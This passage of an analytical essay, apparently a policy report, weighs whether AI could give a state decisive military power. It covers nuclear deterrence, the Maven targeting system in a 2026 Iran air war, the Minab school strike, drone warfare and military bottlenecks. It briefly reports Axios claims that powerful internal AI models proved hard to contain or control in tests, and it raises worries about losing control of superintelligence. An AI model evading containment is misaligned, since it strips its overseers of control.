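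Winter-Levy notes that specialists still dispute whether an incomplete strike would be useless. Under a policy called damage limitation, the United States has long tried to be able to destroy many of an enemy's weapons, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A rational leader with a 95 per cent effective strike would still be deterred from using it, but the leader's threats in a crisis would be more believable, which could bring more bargaining power. The summary's claim that the geopolitical stakes would be unchanged therefore goes too far.

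The summary also cites the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons and did not use them to conquer the world. Ethical and political restraint was part of the reason, but the country also lacked the means, with only about fifty bombs in mid-1948. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a state that could disarm every rival would do.

### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

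Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, answers the critics in more detail than most supporters do. He lists six things an attacker must do: prevent the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, shoot down any surviving missiles, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. In his view, no law of physics forbids any of these, and the main obstacle has been cost.

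Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to defeat it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then afford fleets of radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. He thinks a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

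His numbers do not quite support this. A tenfold saving would reduce the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. In his example of a favourable ratio, interceptors cost $100,000 each, which would require a hundredfold saving. A rich state could still outspend a poor one at equal prices. Pimpale also uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI removed nine-tenths of both and left manufacturing alone, total costs would fall by 44 to 62 per cent. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to make manufacturing and components far cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this, because much of the price of a specialised part pays for engineering and testing. His example is a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few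 thousand dollars' worth of parts.

Timing is a greater difficulty, because rivals would see thousands of satellites and interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond. Pimpale accepts that they could build more weapons, but thinks the leader could counter each new silo for less than the silo cost. That holds only while the rival has no comparable AI. If the rival is six months behind, its costs will fall six months later, long before the leader has finished. Pimpale's scenario therefore works only if the leader is several years ahead or can keep the rival from using advanced AI at all.

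Winter-Levy describes a faster and less visible danger. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. If AI suddenly became able to find mobile launchers in that data, Russia or China might not notice, because nothing would change in orbit or on the ground. He thinks the central question is whether AI improves a state's ability to find weapons faster than its rivals can adapt. This happened on a small scale during parts of the Cold War, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all at once. A very fast advance in AI could open a similar gap, and both he and Lalwani want governments to take that possibility seriously.

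Both sides extrapolate at the fifth step. Fearon and Weisiger can cite eighty years in which every threat to nuclear forces met a countermeasure, but none of those threats was developed with superintelligence. Research on detecting submarines supports Pimpale's case, though no one has shown that detection works across an ocean against an enemy who is trying to hide. The burden of proof is heavier for those who expect AI to end deterrence, because the attacker needs every part of its plan to work, while the defender needs only one weapon to get through.

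Leaders could also act on a mistaken belief. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident that their forces would survive an attack. A government that wrongly thought AI had exposed its submarines might hand more launch decisions to machines or put its missiles on higher alert.

### What a leader could gain without defeating deterrence

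If nuclear deterrence holds, the leading state could still gain a great deal, though it would not dominate all other states. Goldstein and Salib note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States enough to make a nuclear response believable. A state with much better AI could win many wars of that kind. They conclude that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it would lose its power to police the world but could still protect its own territory.

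Even total military superiority might not bring political control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it lost both wars. Weisiger adds that AI propaganda could make occupation harder, because people who suspected a machine was manipulating them would resist more. Supporters can reply that the leading state might demand only that other states shut down their AI programmes, which would not require governing them. A threat could achieve this more easily than a change of government.

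### Keeping control, and the conditions for a race

The sixth step is that the leader can control what it has built. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine, since both expect AI to become enormously powerful soon. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no evidence can yet show that people can control one. In 2023, OpenAI formed a team to solve the problem within four years, said that success was not guaranteed, and disbanded the team less than a year later.

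Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask what must be true for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They give two conditions:

- Military capability must rise extremely fast or in a single leap, because other states could keep up with a gradual improvement.
- The new capability must undermine existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

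They add that rivals must not recognise the danger in time to stop the project. The argument for racing also assumes that governments are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean, since otherwise they would have no reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is very dangerous if these conditions hold, though they do not argue that the conditions will hold. A rational rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres first. It would hold back only if it did not understand the threat, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. But a project of this size would be hard to hide, and a rival that thinks it can win must be close behind, so the leader cannot count on winning.

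The same conditions make the sixth step less likely. The leap has to be very fast to be decisive, which leaves less time to find out whether the AI does what its owners want. If they lost control, they would face a system that could, by assumption, defeat the armed forces of a great power. Someone who believes in a decisive advantage can accept all this and still want to race because they expect China or the United States to do so anyway. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. They think states could escape it by agreeing not to build superintelligence and checking that everyone complied.

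Katzke and Futerman's last objection applies even if one state wins the race and keeps control of its AI. An AI that could overpower foreign armies would give the people directing it the same power at home, and both authors doubt that American democracy would survive this.

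## What has AI done in war so far?

Armed forces already use AI, mostly to find targets and match weapons to them. The United States relied heavily on AI in the air war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The arguments about a decisive advantage concern more powerful AI that nobody has yet built.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The main American tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out the steps from data to strike in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*:

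1. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In 2024 the version for the Middle East drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and the system ranks the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike.
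4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites.

Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Much of the gain in speed may therefore come from combining the data, with or without advanced AI. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

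Claude, Anthropic's language model, became part of the system after the company made an agreement with Palantir in November 2024. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary English and use it to look for patterns in thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also request a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

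Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, repeats one official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. The official worked for the agency that produced Maven's vision models, and so was partly judging that agency's own product.

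Speed is also easier to measure than accuracy. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions are probably better, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance against Iran.

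The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon cleared seven other companies' models for its most secret networks in May.

### How many targets, and how long for each?

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison with 2003 is the better guide to how much the bombing itself changed, because it uses an actual campaign as the baseline rather than an estimate of what was once possible.

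By 8 April, after 38 days, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla gives a higher average of around 500 a day for the opening weeks. That is at the top of CSIS's estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, and it is hard to fit with the White House total. Three weeks at 500 a day would have left only about 150 a day for the rest of the period.

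Arquilla also writes that the Air Force wants AI to help it hit 1,000 targets an hour. But Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* gives that figure as the number of targets Maven can propose, and NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* refers to "a thousand decisions". These versions are more plausible, since no air force could bomb 24,000 targets a day for long.

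Arquilla calculates that people would have just under three minutes to review each target at 500 targets a day, and under four seconds at 1,000 an hour. His calculation assumes that they review one target at a time. The last column below gives the time per target if 20 people, the size of the team in the exercises, split the work and all worked around the clock.

| Rate | One target at a time | Shared among 20 reviewers |
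|---|---|---|
| 340 a day (White House average) | 4 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 500 a day (Arquilla) | 3 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 1,000 a day (first day of the war) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day (Maven's reported capacity) | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour (the goal) | 4 seconds | 72 seconds |

At the rates of the Iran war, a modest staff could have examined each target with some care, though reviewers also need sleep and have other duties. At 1,000 targets an hour, they could do little more than glance at each one. Commanders decide whether the time Maven saves on collecting data goes into checking targets or striking more of them.

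Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. Kane and Chaudhry warn of this habit, called automation bias, and think language models make it worse by presenting suggestions fluently and with precise coordinates.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 175.

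The site had once been part of a military base, and the base's other buildings still stood next door. A preliminary assessment by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that intelligence maps did not show the change to civilian use. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). On this account, the Americans aimed at the building but may not have known it was a school, which the out-of-date records would explain.

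Maven's role is less certain. In March, American officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had taken the old label from military records and put the site among its recommended targets. They also thought some staff had trusted the recommendations too much. EconoTimes's summary of their account adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and no account suggests that the software ordered the attack.

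These versions are compatible. People failed to update a record, Maven passed the mistake on, and other people failed to catch it. A US official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but by late October the Pentagon had not published them.

Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Such errors clearly can happen without a language model. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can still amplify them. A system that turns old records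 into target lists in minutes does leave people less time to notice a mistake.

AI could also have helped to prevent the strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd. So far, though, there is little sign that AI has made bombing safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

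The missiles hit the intended building, but the planners were wrong about it. Poor knowledge of targets had also limited American bombing in 1943 and 1991, and accurate weapons and fast software did not fix that problem here.

### What did the bombing of Iran achieve?

The official claims are mostly about numbers and speed. The White House tally includes more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools were helping American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. When a ceasefire took hold in April, the White House said the operation had crushed the Iranian threat.

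The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders, but the government survived. By November, The Irish Times was calling Khamenei's son Mojtaba the supreme leader (*Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue*, 2026).

The war did not end either, although the two countries signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end it. In July the United States resumed bombing for several weeks in response to Iranian fire on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), by early December talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the spring. American ships were blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the strait and was still claiming attacks on ships there.

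Arquilla thinks the air war on Iran shows that strategic bombing has failed again, even with AI, and that AI will not make it work. He writes that Air Force generals and others in the Pentagon have told him they hope it finally will. Steckler, who is more favourable to military AI, agrees that AI did not bring strategic success, though it greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes.

Nine months after the first strikes, Iran's government had not given in, which supports Arquilla's main point. His comparison with Billy Mitchell is less exact, because it suggests a campaign closer to Douhet's plan to terrify a population than this one was. Only about 11 per cent of the targets the White House counted were industrial, and many of the others were air defences and command posts. In Pape's terms, the campaign was largely an attempt at decapitation and denial.

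A defender of the campaign could argue that it damaged armed forces, as bombing can, and that nobody should have expected more. That would be a reasonable case for calling the bombing useful, but not decisive. American officials now say that the blockade will soon force Iran to make concessions. If it does, historians will find it hard to separate the effect of the blockade from that of the bombing, as they do with Japan in 1945, which was under both at once.

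### Ukraine and Gaza

In Ukraine, AI has mattered most in small drones. A pilot steers most of them by radio, so each side jams the other's signals. One answer is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone there if the link fails. A Ukrainian company sells a module that does this for about $300. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army that once needed five to ten drones to reach a target would need one or two, although the strikes remain imprecise.

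Both armies also found a simpler answer, connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam. Russia gained an early advantage with these drones because senior Ukrainians at first thought them too crude. Both sides have learned to deceive cameras with inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. A Ukrainian developer quoted by Air Force Times says automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

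People still do most of the work. Every drone system needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. Arquilla nevertheless sees Ukraine as the model for using AI well. He credits its drones with helping to slow the Russian army's daily advance to less than the British managed on the Somme, and he would rather see AI support troops in this way than choose targets in distant cities. But drones have not won the war for either side, and an advantage seldom lasts when the enemy can copy the device or buy the same parts. Ukrainians have found American-designed Nvidia processors in Russian drones.

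In Gaza, the Israeli armed forces used a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to recommend targets. Arquilla argues that officers deferred to its recommendations, and links this to the deaths of tens of thousands of civilians. The death toll alone cannot establish that link, because commanders who accepted high civilian losses could have caused the same toll without AI. The war also doesn't show what AI-guided bombing can do by itself, because Israel invaded on the ground as well. Hamas's main protection from air attack was the tunnel network it had built before the war.

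### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, asks why AI has not changed the American armed forces more. He uses autonomous drones as his main case and sorts the obstacles into eight kinds:

| Bottleneck | An example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models that fit on a small device do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army tried until 2025 to pair Apache helicopters with an ageing drone, the Shadow, that units were leaving at home |
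| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that building a drone in America, without Chinese parts, costs 100 times as much |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 but could not begin operations until 2019 |
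| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain delayed an AI software update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, unsure how it would work in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s could wait up to an hour for permission to fire |

Steckler took part in the Shadow programme. In 2021 the Army named his squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army kept publishing papers praising the pairing for months after announcing its end. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders no good way to report failure.

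Software spreads more easily than drones. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and Palantir claims the number has doubled every six months. Simple hardware can also be fielded quickly. A small American company won a contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, and it was flying in combat less than a year later. Its designers had copied the Iranian Shahed, so the stronger state learned from the weaker one.

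Fearon expected a similar delay between having an idea for a weapon and fielding it, and Steckler's examples support him. A believer in superintelligence could reply that governments drop their usual procedures when they are frightened enough. Ukraine, for example, cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. Steckler accepts that a total war against an equal enemy would reduce most of the obstacles, but he doubts that the United States could overcome the industrial ones in time, because it would need factories and replacements for Chinese parts that do not yet exist.

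### How much can this evidence bear?

The war on Iran is good evidence that striking targets faster does not by itself make a government give in. It is much weaker evidence about how AI affected the result. Governments held out against heavy bombing long before anyone used computers to choose targets, so Iran might have held out whether American planners processed 100 targets a day or 5,000. To separate the effect of AI, we would need two similar campaigns, one with Maven and one without, and no such pair exists. For the same reason, the failure to coerce Iran does not show that Maven was useless. Without it, the United States might have struck fewer targets or lost more aircraft.

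The war is also almost no evidence about superintelligence. Suppose that in February 2026 one person who believed superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage and another who doubted it had both estimated the chance that AI-aided bombing would fail to make Iran give in by December. Neither would have thought Maven was superintelligent, so both might have said 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the failure would give neither a reason to change their mind.

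Iran's case counts against bolder claims about the AI that armed forces already have. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, has said that a system that cuts the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Iran had nothing known to match Maven, yet in December it was still claiming attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

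## Are beliefs about AI's decisive power protected in the same ways?

Karp was praising a system that his own company sells. He could still be right, since airmen also had a stake in the bomber and some of what they promised came true. But interests, restated claims and secrecy together made the airmen's mistakes hard to correct. All three could also affect people who expect AI to be decisive and people who doubt it.

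### Who gains from the belief?

AI companies have the most to gain from the belief that AI will be decisive. A race that one country will win for good seems to justify giving them electricity, building permits and public money faster than if AI were merely useful. The White House, on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, promises to win such a race and lists faster federal permits for data centres among its measures. Companies can also cite the prospect of a Chinese victory when people want them to slow down.

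The belief also attracts investors. Anthropic was raising money when it predicted that the leading companies of 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. Aschenbrenner writes without hedging in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

Military offices and contractors benefit too. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. In the announcement, Cameron Stanley said the office's mission was to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The office supports Maven, so officials who accept that goal have a reason to give it more money. In March 2025, after a closed meeting with military officials,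 Senator Mike Rounds urged the Pentagon to work immediately with private AI developers (The Washington Times, 2025).

The Pentagon and AI companies have less need to believe in AI's decisive power than the RAF had to believe in air power's in the 1920s, when it had to find a task that the army and navy could not perform. The Pentagon would keep an AI office even if its tools were useful but not decisive. AI companies earn most of their money from businesses and consumers, whose purchases don't depend on AI being militarily decisive.

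The belief can even hurt a company, because a government that thinks a product could decide a war will want to control it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

People in the industry also warn that AI could escape human control or be too unsafe to release, and these warnings have no equivalent in the history of the bomber. Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits (quoted in Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe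 to release* (Axios, 2026) reports that many staff at the two companies no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some want training to stop.

Some executives may give such warnings as a form of advertising, since only a very powerful product could be so dangerous. That doesn't explain the warnings from staff who want their company to stop, because many of them own shares that would lose value if it did. Their warnings are good evidence that they are sincere. But most airmen were sincere too, so sincerity doesn't show that a belief is correct. A person can also fear losing control of AI while still believing that whoever keeps control will dominate everyone else.

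Research institutes depend on funders. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which co-commissioned the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is funded by RAND's own income and by gifts from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and what it published supports this. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate in March 2025 that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". Six months later, he and his fellow editors published Fearon's argument that this is too unlikely to justify an arms race.

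Funders may have more influence on which questions researchers ask. A programme on the geopolitics of AGI will mostly commission papers about what happens if AGI arrives, just as the airmen who staffed the bombing survey with economists ensured that it would study industries. This bias is much milder than hiding bad results.

The interests behind the two beliefs are therefore only partly alike. Far more money is at stake now than in the 1920s, but the organisations could survive without the belief in AI's decisive power, and some of the most worried critics of AI also profit from it.

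### AI without limits

Fearon complains that many arguments about AGI resemble Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. He illustrates this with an imaginary exchange about nuclear weapons:

1. AGI might break into the networks that control a rival's weapons. The rival can disconnect them from outside networks.
2. AGI might then brainwash or blackmail the people who run those networks, or even the country's leaders. Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems.
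3. AGI might build a perfect missile defence. The rival can smuggle bombs into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs.
4. AGI might detect every attempt at smuggling. Fearon answers, "That would really be something."

Someone arguing that AGI would be decisive answers each objection by crediting AGI with a new power, so no objection can succeed. Fearon thinks useful policy discussion is impossible if people may credit AGI with anything the laws of physics allow. There would be endless possible threats and no protection against them, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. Assuming that AGI has no limits but the laws of physics therefore undermines the case for racing as well as the case for relying on deterrence.

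Airmen adjusted their theory after raids had failed, while the player in Fearon's exchange adjusts the claim before anyone has tested it. In both cases, no evidence can count against the claim.

Some military writing does resemble Calvinball. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls AGI "the ultimate asymmetric weapon". He imagines an AI that writes a doctoral dissertation in a month, then a thousand copies of it that write a thousand, then a million dissertations in a week, a day and finally an hour. A million an hour is about 730,000 times the output of the thousand copies. That would require vastly more computers or vastly more efficient software, and many dissertations depend on experiments that take months however fast the author thinks.

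Fearon suggests starting with what a superintelligence could not do. It could not send anything faster than light. It could not predict with certainty whether two countries will be at war in two years, because too many small events affect the outcome. It also could not find a perfect way to combine people's preferences into a collective decision, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions.

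AGI could still do a great deal within these limits, as Fearon admits. Arrow's theorem rules out an ideal voting rule, but a government at war does not need one because it gives orders. An attacker does not need to be certain about the future if the odds are good. Fearon's limits are more useful for ruling out the most extreme claims than for showing that AGI could not be decisive.

### Weapons nobody can describe

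The hardest claim to assess is that superintelligence will invent a weapon nobody has thought of. Weisiger accepts that, almost by definition, nobody can predict what such a weapon would look like. Mitre gave the Senate a more specific example, a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back through its own networks. Experts can argue about whether that attack is possible, but they cannot evaluate a weapon nobody has described.

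Worrying about unknown weapons is reasonable. Almost nobody in 1930 could have described the atomic bomb, and fifteen years later it let one aircraft destroy a city. Someone who puts a 10 per cent chance on a surprise of that size is expressing ordinary uncertainty. But it is a mistake to treat the surprise as likely because nobody can rule it out, or to assume that only the leader will benefit from it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* uses the same uncertainty to argue against racing. If a war between AI systems might involve weapons and tactics that nobody knows about yet, a state that is ahead today cannot be confident of winning.

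Claims that AI will produce some unnamed decisive weapon closely parallel claims about the bomber. Portal and Sinclair said that German morale was weak without saying what would show it was breaking, and critics have just as little to check when the weapon is unnamed.

### Dates, and three claims put to the test

Bomber Command's predicted year of victory kept moving later, but forecasts of AGI have recently moved earlier. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022, the researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Some supporters of the dominance argument have also given dates that are easy to check. Aschenbrenner, who thought AGI could arrive by 2027, expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a chapter in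 the collection by Kreps and colleagues, forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer.

The forecast dates of 2027 and 2030 have not passed, so it would be unfair to accuse these forecasters of moving them. Anthropic's forecast to its investors has come due and looks wrong so far. The parallel with military technology does not yet hold for dates. It would hold if those years passed and the same people gave later dates without lowering their confidence.

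Three current explanations of why AI has not yet been decisive do differently on the two requirements for a legitimate excuse:

| Claim | Can others check the condition first? | Have supporters said what would count against the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A lead will become decisive once AI does most AI research | Yes, by measuring how much of the research AI can do | Partly: Aschenbrenner gives a speed of research and a size of lead |
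| A superintelligence will find weapons nobody can now imagine | No, without an agreed threshold for superintelligence | No |
| American forces will be decisively superior once they adopt AI at speed and scale | Yes, by counting users and timing deliveries | No |

The first claim nearly passes, because Aschenbrenner would have been wrong if AI took over the research and progress barely accelerated, or if rivals stayed a few months behind. The second claim fails completely.

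The third restates the Super Intelligence Office's mission as a forecast, and it passes only half the test. Anyone with access can find out how many soldiers use Maven and how long a new drone takes to arrive. But Stanley did not say which opponent the better-equipped force should be able to defeat, how quickly, or at what cost. Without those details, officials can respond to every disappointing result by asking for faster adoption, as Harris responded to doubts about bombing by asking for more bombers.

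### Calling everything "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. Giella reports that the order takes its definition from the existing law on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters, so the order does not use the term as researchers do. The president's science adviser has until 28 November to propose a new legal definition, but Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that only the name has changed until Congress adopts one.

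The label "Super Intelligence" makes it easy to confuse two claims. When an official predicts that Super Intelligence will make the United States dominant, the term could mean all AI or only AI far beyond human ability. If it means all AI, Maven is an example, and the failure to make Iran give in is slight evidence against the prediction. If it means only AI far beyond human ability, the war is almost no evidence either way. An official who never says which one they mean can cite Maven's speed as proof and then dismiss its failures because Maven is not superintelligent. Portal did something similar in 1941, when he went from calling bombing sufficient to calling it necessary.

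Trump said the order was meant to convey the technology's promise and growing abilities, and there is no evidence that he or his officials intended to blur the two meanings. The change has not misled many people either. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models close to real superintelligence. Federal agencies often use both terms on the same page.

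The pressure is greater inside the executive branch, since Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". An analyst there who wants to write that the Pentagon's Super Intelligence is not superintelligent now has to get a supervisor to approve that awkward sentence. The parallel is partial because officials can use the ambiguity, but outsiders can easily see it.

### What laboratories and armed forces keep secret

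Axios also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the companies have found these internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Outsiders therefore have to rely on older public models and insiders' accounts to judge how close AI is to transforming war.

Secrecy about AI only partly resembles the secrecy about bombers in 1941. The secret then was that the bombers performed worse than the public thought. If Axios is right, the laboratories' secret is that their AI performs better than the public can see. Secrecy may therefore lead outsiders to expect too little from AI as easily as too much. But a hidden model can also acquire a reputation that no outsider can check, as the Norden bombsight did. This matters less when outsiders can verify the specific claim. Mathematicians can verify a published machine-checked proof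 without using the unreleased model that produced it, but outsiders have no similar way to verify that a model could disable a country's air defences.

Secrecy about results in war is much closer to the wartime pattern. American officials publicised the number of targets struck in Iran and the speed of decisions, but not Maven's accuracy or the findings on the Minab school. Some of this silence protects real secrets, because Iran could use a list of Maven's mistakes to hide its launchers. But it also means the public hears mainly about speed and volume, on which AI does best. Newspaper readers in 1942 similarly saw photographs of Lübeck but not of the bombs that fell in fields.

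The government has its own arrangements for testing new models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a framework for the most advanced models. Under the framework, companies would voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

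Officials have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since companies could train their models to pass them and criminals could learn from the results. The Butt Report was effective despite being secret, and the American testers may have the same independence and access that Butt had. But outsiders cannot find out whether these testers see the strongest internal models or only those awaiting release, or whether anyone can overrule them. The parallel with earlier beliefs about military technology is therefore partial, and disclosing more about the rules, even without the results, could weaken it further.

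### The Pentagon's test office

More than forty years ago, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to check whether American weapons work in realistic conditions. The office does not answer to the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He argued that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who had run the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do such an enormous job.

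GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts 173 weapon programmes on the office's list in 2025, or about four for each of its 45 civilian and military staff, some of whom are administrators. Employees told GAO that they had to cover more programmes than before or ones outside their expertise. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. The Pentagon also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months when it stopped work on a support contract.

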